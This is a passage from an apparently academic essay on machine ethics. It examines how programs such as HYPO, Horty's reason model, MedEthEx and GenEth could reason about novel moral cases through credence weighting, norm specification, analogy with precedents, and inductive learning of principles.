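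Those models are long out of date, so the method is more relevant here than the score. The researchers had already decided that exceptions depend on a rule's purpose and on a comparison of gains and losses. The model applied this idea to each case, so it could judge new cases well without having found the principle itself. The test also rewarded agreement with the participants, so a model would have lost points for avoiding a mistake that most of them made.

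### Trusting rules less in new situations

Szabo and Modgil suggest a way for a machine to respond when its rules may not fit. The machine spreads its confidence over several moral theories, with credences that add up to 1. They propose that it lower its credence in some rule-based theories in novel situations. Each theory gets a factor between 0 and 1 for each action, which measures how far to trust the theory's evaluation of that action in the present context. One version of the method multiplies each credence by the corresponding factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again.

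One worked example concerns limited computing power, not novelty. A firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade, can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule-based theory. The robot lacks the computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so its credence in utilitarianism is multiplied by 0.1 for the insulin room. This gives 0.06 against 0.4, or 0.13 against 0.87 after rescaling. The same method could model an unforeseen situation if the theories were swapped. A rule-based theory that started at 0.6 would then fall to 0.13 with the same factor.

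This would help with the ambulance if the machine knew that the situation was novel, but the ambulance fits the rule's condition, so something else would have to flag the situation as novel. The consequences of unforeseen situations also tend to be hard to predict, and the authors recommend trusting utilitarian evaluations less when they are. If both theories' credences are multiplied by 0.1, rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4.

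Szabo and Modgil also prove a stranger result, that the machine can choose one action even when every theory ranks another higher. In another version of the hospital example, one theory scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, and a second theory scores them 4 and 3. Both rank the insulin room higher, but the credences differ from room to room, and the weighted totals come out at 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. They do not consider it a problem, but it looks like one. The patient's room wins because the theory with the lower scores has less weight there, which is no reason to prefer saving the patient.

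Even without this flaw, the method would only move the decision from one theory to another. It would stop the machine from relying on the rule against vehicles, but it would not determine what the rule should have been.

### Specification

Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people often resolve moral problems by making their norms more specific. He disliked the usual alternative, in which one weighs conflicting principles by intuition, because he found it arbitrary. A specification narrows a general norm by adding clauses about when, where, how or to whom it applies. By his definition, as Furlan sets it out, one norm specifies another if it meets three conditions:

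1. Everything that satisfies the new norm, read as absolute, also satisfies the old norm, read as absolute.
2. The new norm adds substantive clauses about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Changing its logical form or creating an exception is not enough.
3. The added clauses are relevant to the old norm.

The exception for ambulances is not a specification. An ambulance that drives into the park satisfies "no vehicles except ambulances on call" but violates "no vehicles", so the new rule fails the first condition. Specification works best for norms that leave open how to comply with them, such as "respect patients' autonomy".

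Suppose Ruth signed a directive, while she was competent, that refuses antibiotics if she ever has severe dementia. She now has severe dementia, seems content and has pneumonia. When a nurse offers her antibiotics, she says she wants them. The hospital could specify its norm in either of these ways:

- A: Respect patients' autonomy by following the directives they signed while competent, once they are no longer competent.
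- B: Respect patients' autonomy by following the wishes they can still express, once they are no longer competent, even against an earlier directive.

A and B both add relevant clauses about when and by what means. Following Ruth's directive is one way of respecting her autonomy, and listening to her now is arguably another. But she gets the antibiotics under B and not under A. The original norm implies neither principle, so both are gap-filling, and the three conditions give no basis for choosing between them.

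Checking whether a specification respects the original norm can take as much moral judgment as writing it. For example, whether B meets the first condition depends on what autonomy is. If only a competent person's decisions are autonomous, which may be right, then B protects Ruth's welfare rather than her autonomy and fails that condition.

*Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that specifying a principle always involves an appeal to human goods and evils. To choose between A and B in Ruth's case, one would have to ask whether it is better for her that her life ends as she planned or that she goes on enjoying it. Richardson holds that people should choose the specification that coheres best with everything else they accept on reflection. That test may rule out many candidates, but a hospital that already honours both old wills and present wishes could probably find support for either A or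 B. Furlan complains that defenders of specification have not yet given a satisfactory way to compare rival specifications.

Furlan also finds it inconsistent to say that a specification both satisfies the original norm and changes its content. This objection seems hasty, because a norm that permits several ways of complying changes when people settle on one of them, even though everyone who complies with the new version also complies with the old one. A problem arises if the hospital then drops the general norm, because a doctor who follows every directive but lies to her competent patients satisfies A without respecting autonomy.

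### Who can make a norm binding?

If existing morality does not choose between A and B, perhaps people can settle the matter by adopting one. Richardson defends a claim of this kind in *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018). He thinks morality may have a core that nobody created, but that it leaves some questions objectively indeterminate, and that the moral community has the power to answer them with new norms that bind everyone. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, describes three steps:

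1. Someone has a right, and someone else has the corresponding duty, but what the duty requires is indeterminate. The two of them work out a way to fulfil it.
2. Other people notice the solution and copy it until it becomes a social convention.
3. The moral community ratifies the norm. Apart from disqualified groups, its members broadly recognise it as a reasonable response to a moral problem.

One of Richardson's examples comes from medical research. A new norm forbids trials that give some participants a placebo unless the trial tests whether a relatively cheap and affordable treatment would be better for people in the host community than no treatment. Richardson holds that existing principles had not settled the question before the community did. A moral realist could say that the answer already existed and that researchers took time to find it. The norm's history fits both accounts, so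 the example illustrates Richardson's claim without proving it.

Richardson does not think that agreement alone can create a moral norm. According to *Henry Richardson's Presentation to the Moral Innovation Seminar* (Pinkard, 2015), he pointed out that everyone might agree and still be wrong about an objective norm, and that morality binds people not yet born, which an agreement cannot do. He argued that, because persons are morally equal, the authority to introduce norms must belong to the community as a whole. Someone at the seminar objected that if morality leaves a question open, whatever settles it cannot be a moral reason. Richardson replied that the new norm gets its moral force from a higher-order norm that empowers people to introduce it.

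This reply makes the new norm look less like a creation. The higher-order norm has the form "if the community goes through these steps and arrives at a norm, then follow it". Once the community has done so, the new duty follows, much as the duty to label the food tins followed from an old principle and a chemical finding. Cruft makes a similar point. If you trip and hurt yourself in front of me, I acquire a duty to call an ambulance, but you have only triggered my existing duty to help people in need, not exercised a power over me. A promise is different because the person making it intends to create an obligation by doing so.

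Richardson's account has difficulty passing this test because he requires the two people at the first step not to believe that their question is indeterminate. They can hardly intend to create a duty if they think they are finding out what their duty already is. His reason is that people who thought the matter was open would stop taking the moral considerations seriously. At the seminar he said that people who cannot see the answer still have a duty to do the best they can. Cruft replies that people can know they may be creating a duty and still take care over it, and that knowing this would make them more cautious. He would therefore drop the requirement, and believes the rest of the theory can survive without it. That seems right, since a hospital ethics committee that knows it is choosing between A and B need not choose at random.

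Cruft's other objections concern the scope of the power. Richardson starts from rights, but some duties may be owed to nobody, such as a duty not to destroy an uninhabited planet, and these can also need specification. It is also unclear whether the community can revoke its own norms. Richardson mostly describes the power as filling gaps, and once a norm has filled a gap, the question is no longer indeterminate. But he also writes that future generations could undo any new norm, which would give the community a power to revise norms as well as to fill gaps.

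On either version, a machine that prints specification B has not made it binding on anyone. Nor has it taken Richardson's first step, unless it owes Ruth a duty whose content is indeterminate, as her nurse does. If the nurse reads the machine's proposal, judges that it does justice to Ruth and acts on it, the nurse has taken the first step, and other hospitals can copy it. Pinkard reports that Richardson was open to any mechanism of convergence at the second step, so it need not matter that the idea came from a program. But if thousands of hospitals adopted B because they all used the same software, they would have converged without much thought, and people would still have to recognise the norm as reasonable at the third step.

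A careful machine would also tell the nurse that A and B both fit the hospital's rules, which do not favor either one. If she concluded that the question was indeterminate, Richardson's requirement would prevent her from taking the first step. His procedure would therefore work better with a machine that hid the rival specification than with one that disclosed it. This gives designers of such machines a practical reason to prefer Cruft's view.

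## Reasoning by analogy from decided cases

When a hospital's rules do not settle how to treat a patient like Ruth, the staff can look at what the hospital did for earlier patients. Common-law judges routinely reason from earlier cases, and most computer models of such reasoning are about law. People also reason from cases in moral argument. Someone who thinks a doctor did wrong by telling an employer about a patient's epilepsy will probably think that a pharmacist should not tell the employer either.

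The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, divides the process into five steps:

1. A source case, A, has characteristics x, y and z. (Someone learned of an illness while caring for a patient, passed it on without his consent, and was a doctor.)
2. A target case, B, shares some of them and has a further characteristic q. (The pharmacist also learned of the illness while caring for the patient and also lacks his consent, but is not a doctor.)
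3. The law treats A in a certain way. (In the moral version, people judge that the doctor did wrong.)
4. Some principle explains why A gets this treatment.
5. Because of what B shares with A, the same principle covers B, so B should get the same treatment.

Sunstein calls the fourth step the crucial and most difficult one. He allows that the principle may be "announced, created, or discovered" while one thinks about the two cases, so a new principle could enter here. "Doctors must keep their patients' secrets" and "anyone who learns a secret while caring for a patient must keep it" both explain the verdict on the doctor. Only the second covers the pharmacist, and nothing in the first three steps favours it.

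Sunstein thinks this step is often manageable because people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what justifies it. *Bad Beginnings*, a critique of Sunstein, explains that on his view, people with conflicting moral theories accept the same low-level norms and use them to decide which cases are alike. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that pharmacists should keep patients' secrets. No complete moral theory is universally accepted, but if Sunstein is right, a machine could reason by analogy without one.

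### How HYPO compares cases

The best-known program for arguing from precedents is HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in a book in 1990. It deals with trade secrets and compares cases by their factors, which are features that each favour one side. Suppose a company sues a rival for copying its recipe. The company had taken security measures and the rival had bribed an employee, which both favour the company. But the company had also told outsiders about the recipe, which favours the rival.

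HYPO finds past cases that share factors with the new one and orders them by comparing the sets of shared factors, not just counting them. A precedent that shares the security measures and the disclosure is closer than one that shares only the security measures, because it shares everything the other does and one factor more. A precedent that shares only the bribe is neither closer nor further away than one that shares only the security measures. HYPO cites close precedents decided for the side it is arguing, presents those decided for the other side as counterexamples, and lists the differences a lawyer could use to distinguish each precedent, that is, to argue that it does not control the new case.

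### The co-pilot who refused to fly

Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, accepted that programs like HYPO could help lawyers with research, but denied that they reasoned by analogy. His example is a state where employers may dismiss people for any reason or none, except that the courts have made some exceptions:

- Employers may not dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime, for claiming workers' compensation, or for cooperating with the police about the employer's possible crimes.
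- They may dismiss someone for smoking on the premises, for reporting a bank's possible regulatory violations to a credit bureau, or for political activity outside work that they dislike.

If an airline dismissed a co-pilot for refusing to fly a plane he thought was unsafe, HYPO might compare this to dismissing someone for refusing to commit perjury, since both dismissals threaten to harm third parties. It might also rank the bank case as the closest precedent and flag that a plane crash would be much worse than a regulatory violation, but these comparisons don't settle how a judge should rule.

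Sunstein offers two principles that would:

- An employer may never dismiss an employee for an objectively reasonable judgment that some course of action is necessary to save lives.
- An employer may always dismiss an employee for refusing a superior's reasonable order, if the order is job-related and does not require a crime.

Both principles are consistent with all six decisions. But the co-pilot keeps his job under the first and loses it under the second, assuming that an order can be reasonable even when refusing it is also reasonable. Which precedents are closest depends on which principle one adopts, so closeness cannot be the reason for adopting it. One has to judge which principle is better by asking whether protecting co-pilots would make flying safer or give them a veto over flights when safety was hardly at issue, and whether each principle fits the legal system's other commitments.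 Sunstein conceded that judges may not be able to answer the empirical questions, but guessed that HYPO was even less able to.

Sunstein's argument is about evaluation, and it rules out less than its conclusion suggests. He qualified it in three ways. First, precedents sometimes allow only one result. If an employer may not dismiss someone for helping the authorities investigate drug use, no plausible principle would let it dismiss someone for helping them investigate tax fraud, and a program could work this out. Second, future programs might generate competing principles and give grounds for preferring one of them. Third, research assistance and legal reasoning lie on a continuum, and Ashley had already moved along it by ranking the connections between cases by strength. Sunstein answered "Not yet" to the question of whether computer programs could engage in legal reasoning, and he was describing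 the technology of 2001.

### Replies to Sunstein

Ashley never claimed that HYPO could find the right answer. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, he wrote that lawyers argue from precedents because they cannot prove the right answer by deduction. A theory of arguments from precedent should therefore describe which ones are more persuasive, and HYPO was a step towards such a theory. By that standard, it does not matter that HYPO can't choose between the two principles about dismissal. But a program that only ranks arguments does not arrive at principles, so this defence does not show that HYPO can generate new ones.

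Engle (2002), in *Smoke and Mirrors or Science?*, replied more aggressively that programs already derived principles from cases. A neural network that reads handwriting learns the shape of a letter from examples, without anyone programming the shape. In Engle's worked example, three old cases have the features {1, 2, 3}, {A, B, C} and {A, 2, 3}, and a new case has {1, 2, C}. The new case shares two features with the first old case and only one with each of the others, so the program decides it like the first. The "new rule" is to follow the old case that shares the most features with the new one.

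This example does not answer Sunstein, who had denied that counting similarities could settle anything. The count also depends on how someone describes the cases. If a clerk records C as three separate features, the new case shares three features with the second old case and the result changes. The rule about common elements also works equally well for comparing mushrooms, so it is not a moral or legal principle.

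Engle's point about learning is better. A network can learn that some features matter more than others and could apply those weights to new cases. But if it learns the weights only from the six dismissal decisions, it faces the same difficulty, because both of Sunstein's principles fit all six. Engle suggests that a person could check the program's answers to a few trial cases and correct them. The person would then make the evaluative judgment that Sunstein said was missing.

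### Thomson's violinist

Philosophers often invent the source case. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up in a hospital bed, connected to a famous unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney disease. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you disconnect yourself. Most readers judge that you may disconnect yourself.

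Thomson was responding to the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus is a person and a person's right to life outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in her body. The violinist is certainly a person with a right to life. If you may disconnect him, his right to life does not always outweigh your right to decide what happens in your body, and the argument fails even if the fetus is a person.

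It is less clear which principle should replace the one that failed. At least three would explain the verdict:

- Nobody has a right to use another person's body unless she has given him that right.
- Nobody has to keep alive a person whom others have attached to her by force.
- One may stop keeping a person alive, though one may not kill him.

These principles differ in how they apply to a pregnancy that results from consensual sex. The second does not apply, the third depends on whether abortion is a killing, and the first depends on what counts as giving someone a right. Like the co-pilot's precedents, the violinist case rules out one principle but is consistent with several others.

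So the analogy does not produce a principle by itself. Whether it reveals one depends on what the reader already believed, even though every reader sees the same words. If a reader's other judgments already committed her to the first principle, she has learned to put it into words, and it is newly stated for her. If she had no view about such situations, it fills a gap. If she used to believe that the right to life always comes first, it is a revising principle.

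Swaminathan argues in *Analogy Reversed* that lawyers and judges first reach a decision without relying on analogy, guided by tacit knowledge of what the legal community is likely to accept, and then select and frame a past case to persuade others. Thomson may likewise have already been convinced that abortion is often permissible and built her example to fit. If so, the analogy would not explain how she reached her view, but a reader who changes her mind because of it has still learned something. Sunstein takes a middle position, that analogies partly help people reach conclusions by helping them see and assess the principles they are committed to.

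### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty's reason model, unlike HYPO, includes an account of what a decision commits later judges to. *AA-RM Wrestling* (Rigoni 2021) explains the model in fairly non-technical terms. In the model, a decided case consists of the factors for each side, the outcome, and a rule. The rule has the form "if these factors are present, this side wins", and it may include only factors that favour the winner. It is a default, so a later case can override it.

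Each decision also creates a priority. If R is the set of factors in the rule and L is the set of all the factors that favoured the losing side, the judge has ranked R above L, written R > L. Any set that includes all of R then also outranks any set drawn from L. Later judges may decide as they like as long as the priorities remain consistent, which means that no two sets of factors outrank each other.

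Here is a moral example. Nora promised Sam not to tell anyone how much he drinks. In the first case, Sam's brother is worried and asks her about it. In the second, the brother asks again after Sam has started driving drunk, which puts other people in danger. Suppose that people have judged both cases as follows:

| Case | For keeping the secret | For telling | Verdict | Rule | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
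| 1 | promise | worry | keep | if promise, keep | {promise} > {worry} |
| 2 | promise | worry, danger | tell | if danger, tell | {danger} > {promise} |

The second verdict is consistent with the first because danger was not a factor in case 1. In a third case, Nora has promised to keep the secret of another friend, Omar. He also drives drunk and has a worried relative who asks, but telling would cost him his job. The factors are {promise, job} against {worry, danger}. Case 1 does not settle the matter, since the promise outranked only the worry. Nor does case 2, in which the danger outranked a promise without a job at stake. Two verdicts are therefore open:

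- Nora should tell because of the danger. This adds the priority {danger} > {promise, job}.
- Nora should keep the secret because of the promise and the job together. This distinguishes case 2 and adds the rule "if promise and job, keep", with the priority {promise, job} > {worry, danger}.

Either verdict fills a gap, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them. A program could pick a verdict at random, add the resulting rule and remain consistent. I would want more than consistency from anyone advising Nora, and so would Sunstein.

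Sometimes the precedents do settle a new case. If Nora has made a promise, nobody asks, and the drunk driver has no job to lose, the factors are {promise} against {danger}, and she has to tell. Keeping the secret would rank {promise} above {danger}, which contradicts case 2. But this depends on the reason given in case 2, because the same verdict can establish different principles depending on the reason for it. If people had said there that the worry and the danger together justified telling, the priority would have been {worry, danger} > {promise}, and a case like Nora's, with no worried relative, would have remained open.

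Rigoni argues that distinguishing a precedent always requires a new rule, since setting the old rule aside does not by itself decide the new case. The old rule stays in the system with a lower priority, whereas overruling deletes and replaces it. But distinguishing never creates a new factor. Suppose Nora had no promise to keep because she learned about the drinking by reading Sam's diary. How she found out may well matter morally, but a system without a factor for stolen secrets cannot take it into account until someone adds one.

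This limits the principles that the system can reach. Two factors on each side allow only six rules, three for keeping secrets and three for telling them. Ten factors on each side allow 2,046. A programmer could list all of them before anyone judged a case, so in Boden's terms the system explores a space without transforming it.

Rigoni describes an extension in which lower-level factors determine whether a higher-level factor is present. An offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange support the conclusion that there was an agreement, and similar factors could help decide whether Nora's nod was a promise. The extension makes the system more useful, but somebody has to list the lower-level factors too. The reason model also leaves open how to extract the factors from a judge's opinion.

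*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds on Horty's work to design moral agents. The agents learn a theory of reasons, infer their obligations from it, and are supposed to act accordingly. This makes the reasons behind an action explicit. The kind of novelty the theory could contain again depends on its starting vocabulary.

### Cases in engineering ethics

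Bruce McLaren applied the approach behind HYPO to ethics. In the 1990s, he and Ashley built Truth-Teller, which compares pairs of cases about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons the two cases share and the reasons that distinguish them. McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, uses decisions by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. A user describes a new case in a restricted language, and SIROCCO suggests earlier cases and provisions of the engineers' code that may be relevant.

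The engineers' code requires them to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. An engineer cannot deduce from this what to do when a client asks her to keep quiet about faulty wiring in a building he is about to sell. McLaren proposed that the board gives such abstract principles their content by connecting them with the facts of one case after another. If he is right, the board fills gaps in the code whenever it decides a hard case, even when it quotes only familiar provisions. SIROCCO helps people find these decisions, but it does not make new ones, and McLaren deliberately left the moral judgment to the user.

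### Cases that nobody has described

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, argue that programs of this kind cannot handle truly novel situations. The systems they review compare cases only after the relevant features of each case have been fixed. In hard cases, people often use analogies to decide what those features are, and these analogies compare things in the world, such as people or vehicles, rather than sets of factors.

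One of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples starts from *Dillon v. Legg*, a 1968 Californian decision in which a mother won the right to sue a driver for her distress after she saw him kill her child. The court said that it matters how closely the plaintiff was related to the victim. In *Reasoning by Precedent*, the philosopher Katharina Stevens (2018) defends a role for analogy in guiding judges' discretion, and she imagines a kindergarten teacher who sees such an accident. Like a mother, the teacher may love the child because she has taken care of him, but she also takes care of many others, and less intimately than a mother does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add Juliet's nurse, who brought Juliet up and seems more attached to her than her real mother is. The interesting question is whether these relationships are close enough, and a program can do the rest once somebody has answered it.

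In *California v. Carney* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered whether the police needed a warrant to search a motor home in a car park. They did not need a warrant to search a car, partly because people expect less privacy in cars than in houses. One could compare the motor home to a car or a house, and its living area to a suitcase or a glove compartment. The majority based its decision on how people were using the motor home at the time, which it judged by location, so a motor home in a trailer park might have counted as a house. By arguing about an analogy, the judges arrived at features that future cases would have to take into account, which distinguishing in the reason model cannot do.

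A program would need a great deal of common sense to argue like this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that it would take the form of an ontology, an organised description of things, their properties and their relations. The most ambitious attempt to write one by hand is CYC, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. After thirteen years it contained almost a million statements, such as "nobody can be in two places at once", about roughly 50,000 terms. But the teams who used it in an American military research project still had to add some 8,000 concepts and 80,000 statements just for the first year's problems. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that an ontology large enough for novel cases is infeasible. They also doubt machine learning, because it learns from past cases and typically predicted only 70 to 80 per cent of verdicts correctly.

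Their argument about scale is much weaker now, because language models learn much of this common sense from text, and nobody has to write down what kindergarten teachers do or what people keep in a motor home. The evidence from 2025 on how well the models use this knowledge in analogies is mixed. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave GPT models puzzles that required changing a string of letters in the same way as an example. When they scrambled the order of the alphabet, people still did well but the models got noticeably worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that a model could solve such puzzles if it was allowed to write and run code, which suggests that it had trouble with counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, not with analogy.

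In 2025, Li Zhang, Ashley and two colleagues ran a test more relevant to ethics than those using strings of letters. Language models had to distinguish legal cases described by factors. The models were good at listing the differences between two cases, but much worse at working out which differences were still significant once the other factors had been considered, and they got most of those answers wrong. Newer models may well do better. But the researchers derived the correct answers from a fixed hierarchy of factors, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could find a factor missing from that hierarchy.

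Atkinson and Bench-Capon's second argument does not depend on scale. The two sides in *Carney* disagreed about what kind of thing a motor home is, and no ontology written beforehand could have contained the correct answer, because there wasn't one until the judges decided the case. This is a good reason to doubt that a program could predict such decisions reliably, but it gives little support to their conclusion that only human lawyers can provide the arguments. The lawyers in *Carney* also had to argue without knowing how the judges would classify a motor home. A program that suggested looking at where the motor home was parked would have contributed as much as a lawyer who suggested it.

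## Learning principles from judged cases

Two conflicting principles fitted the same six decisions about dismissal, and HYPO could not choose between them. A learning program would have chosen one, because its designers build in a preference for some candidate principles over others. In the best-known experiment of this kind in ethics, a program called MedEthEx used only four verdicts to learn a principle that its makers believed nobody had stated before.

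### A patient refuses treatment

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson developed MedEthEx in the mid-2000s. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) describes the dilemma they chose for it. A doctor has recommended a treatment, and her patient, a competent adult, has refused it. The doctor can accept his decision or try again to change his mind. She should not challenge him needlessly, but she may suspect that he has misunderstood something or that his family has pressured him.

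Three prima facie duties from a well-known textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress bear on her choice. Respect for autonomy is the duty to respect the patient's decisions, nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm him, and beneficence is the duty to promote his welfare. Ross had relied on intuition to resolve conflicts between such duties. The Andersons thought intuition was no use to a machine and not much better for people, who may have no intuition about a case or may favour whichever duty suits them.

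They scored each action on each duty from -2 (a strong violation) to +2 (strong compliance), with 0 if the duty plays no part. In one of their cases, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, so he refuses an antibiotic. It would probably prevent complications, though not severe ones, and he understands this. The scores are:

| | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
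| Accept | +2 | -1 | -1 |
| Try again | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| Accept minus try again | +3 | -2 | -2 |

The learner compares only the differences in the bottom row. Accepting is three points better for autonomy and two points worse for each of the other duties. According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept this refusal, so (+3, -2, -2) is a positive example of a preferable action. Each verdict also gives a negative example, with the signs reversed. Here it is (-3, +2, +2), because trying again is not preferable to accepting.

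The Andersons counted 18 possible profiles for this dilemma (2 × 3 × 3). A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, accepting it may allow no, some or great harm, and the patient may lose no, some or much benefit. The Andersons took the correct answers from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and they believed that bioethicists agreed on these answers. The program learned a principle from the answers for four profiles, and this principle gave the correct answers for the other 14.

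### From four verdicts to a principle

MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) describe the general task in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*. Given background knowledge B and a set of positive and negative examples, the program looks for a hypothesis H that, together with B, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Unlike the conclusion of a deduction, a principle learned this way need not follow from the verdicts in the examples.

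*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains the search in detail for a later program. Four invented patients show how it works. The last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, in that order. If a refusal is not fully autonomous, accepting it scores only +1 for autonomy, so the difference in autonomy is 2 instead of 3.

| Patient | Fully autonomous? | Harm if the doctor accepts | Benefit lost | Right action | Differences |
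|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | great | much | accept | (+3, -4, -4) |
| Boris | no | some | none | try again | (-2, +2, 0) |
| Carla | no | none | much | try again | (-2, 0, +4) |
| Dev | no | none | some | accept | (+2, 0, -2) |

The program starts with the most general hypothesis, that every action is preferable to every other. It expresses this as a lower bound of -4 on each of the three differences, which any pair of actions meets. It then raises the bounds until they exclude the negative examples:

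1. Alice's negative example is (-3, +4, +4). Raising the bound on autonomy to -2 excludes it.
2. Boris's negative example, (+2, -2, 0), still meets all the bounds. Raising the bound on nonmaleficence to -1 excludes it.
3. The new bound also excludes Alice's positive example, which has -4 for nonmaleficence. The program therefore adds a separate clause for her. To keep Boris's negative example out of this clause, it has to raise the bound on autonomy to 3.
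4. The program continues in this way with Carla and Dev until the clauses cover every positive example and no negative one.

Write ΔA, ΔN and ΔB for the differences in autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. One action is then preferable to the other if

ΔA ≥ 3,
or ΔA ≥ -2 and ΔN ≥ 1,
or ΔA ≥ -2 and ΔB ≥ 3,
or ΔA ≥ -1 and ΔN ≥ -1 and ΔB ≥ -3.

Accepting a refusal never scores better than trying again on nonmaleficence or beneficence, so the two middle clauses can only favour trying again. They amount to the principle that the Andersons report: a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The other two clauses specify when she should accept. The man who refused the antibiotic was not among the four patients, but his case meets ΔA ≥ 3, so the doctor should accept his decision.

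The principle is stricter than it looks. Because Alice's refusal is fully autonomous, the principle implies that her doctor should not try even once more to change her mind, although she may die. Many doctors would probably want to ask again.

A simpler design would give each duty a weight and choose the action with the higher weighted total. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as working this way, but Anderson and Anderson report proving that such weights cannot capture how the duties interact. The invented patients illustrate the problem. If a, n and b are the weights of autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, accepting Alice's refusal requires 3a > 4n + 4b, challenging Boris requires n > a, and challenging Carla requires 2b > a. The last two conditions imply that 4n + 4b > 6a, so 3a would have to be greater than 6a, which is impossible unless autonomy has a negative weight.

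### Was the principle new?

Anderson and Anderson wrote that their principle was clearly implicit in the ethicists' judgments but had "never before been explicitly stated". They offered it as evidence that machine learning can discover novel and useful principles in ethics. Whether it supports that claim depends on what the principle is compared with.

The principle is newly stated compared with the ethicists' judgments, as the Andersons' description implies. If ethicists already agreed about all 18 profiles, it summarises their verdicts without adding any. Such a summary can still be useful, because people who judge cases well may be unable to say what their judgments have in common.

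The principle gives answers for the other 14 profiles, which the four verdicts that the program received do not imply. Each of these profiles could have either answer, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to complete the list, and the program arrived at the one that the ethicists endorsed.

It is harder to establish whether anyone had stated the principle before, and the Andersons said only that they believed nobody had. Its parts were familiar. Soft paternalism is the view that one may interfere with people's choices for their own good only if those choices are not fully voluntary, and the Andersons themselves point out that Ross thought it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. The exact combination, with "any" for harm and "severe" for lost benefit, may well have been new, but it is a small addition to medical ethics.

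### What the designers supplied

The program narrowed down 16,384 possibilities mostly through the format of its rules, rather than by examining patients. An action that meets a rule's lower bounds still meets them if it does even better by one of the duties, so the format builds in the assumption that doing better by a duty never counts against an action.

There are 262,144 ways to assign "accept" or "try again" to the 18 profiles, and only 175 of them respect this assumption. Only one of those also fits the verdicts on the four invented patients. Since the doctor should accept Alice's refusal despite great harm and much lost benefit, she should accept all nine kinds of fully autonomous refusal. Since some harm is enough to justify challenging Boris, she should challenge the refusal in all six profiles where it is not fully autonomous and accepting it allows harm. Carla's case settles one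 more profile and Dev's settles two. Given these four verdicts, the other 14 follow from the assumption. It is reasonable for these duties, but it is a moral assumption that the program did not learn.

The preference for simple rules can matter just as much. If the designers had used the man who refused the antibiotic instead of Alice, his case and Boris's would have fit the clause "ΔA ≥ 3", but also "ΔA ≥ 3 and ΔN ≥ -2", which does not require the doctor to accept a refusal that allows great harm. The program would have chosen the shorter clause because it never raises a bound further than the examples require. A general preference for short clauses would then have determined how a doctor should treat someone about to die, although no example involved such a patient.

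People also supplied the duties and the scale. The Andersons left out Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, justice, so MedEthEx could not learn a principle that depends on whether another patient needs the bed. The scale has only two degrees of violation, so losing a finger and dying might both count as great harm.

Even with the duties and the scale in place, someone has to score each patient. Suppose a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous turns down a pill for mild headaches. Under the learned principle, the doctor should challenge him if the headaches count as a harm she allows, but accept his decision if relief counts only as a benefit he misses. The answer therefore depends on a classification that someone made before applying the principle.

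The same duties can also be too few when designers reuse a principle. Anderson and Anderson used their principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication and determines when to tell a supervisor that a patient has refused. Notifying the supervisor replaces the option of trying again. This discloses the refusal to another person, but none of the three duties covers confidentiality.

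### GenEth and the missing feature

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, starts without any duties. An ethicist describes a type of dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases one at a time, specifying which features matter and which action is right. From these cases, GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise it if it is present in the wrong action or absent from the right one.

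One example in *GenEth* is about when a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave her in control. The ethicist lists three features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In a later case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, so the ethicist adds two more features: keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

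GenEth learned a five-clause principle from six cases. One clause makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and another makes an action preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. The principle ranks taking control above leaving her alone, because taking control would keep the car in its lane, but it also ranks leaving her alone above taking control, because leaving her alone would protect the child. This contradiction arises even though the principle fits all six training cases. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle, but a manufacturer would want to find this problem before the system is used on the road.

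GenEth detects when two cases have the same profile but different verdicts. Suppose Dev and another patient have identical scores, but the ethicist would accept Dev's refusal and challenge the other patient's. No principle in the current vocabulary can fit both verdicts. If the ethicist stands by both, she has to name a feature that only one case has, or use a wider scale that gives the two cases different scores. She might say the other patient has an infection he could pass on to his children. The next principle GenEth learns can then include the risk to others.

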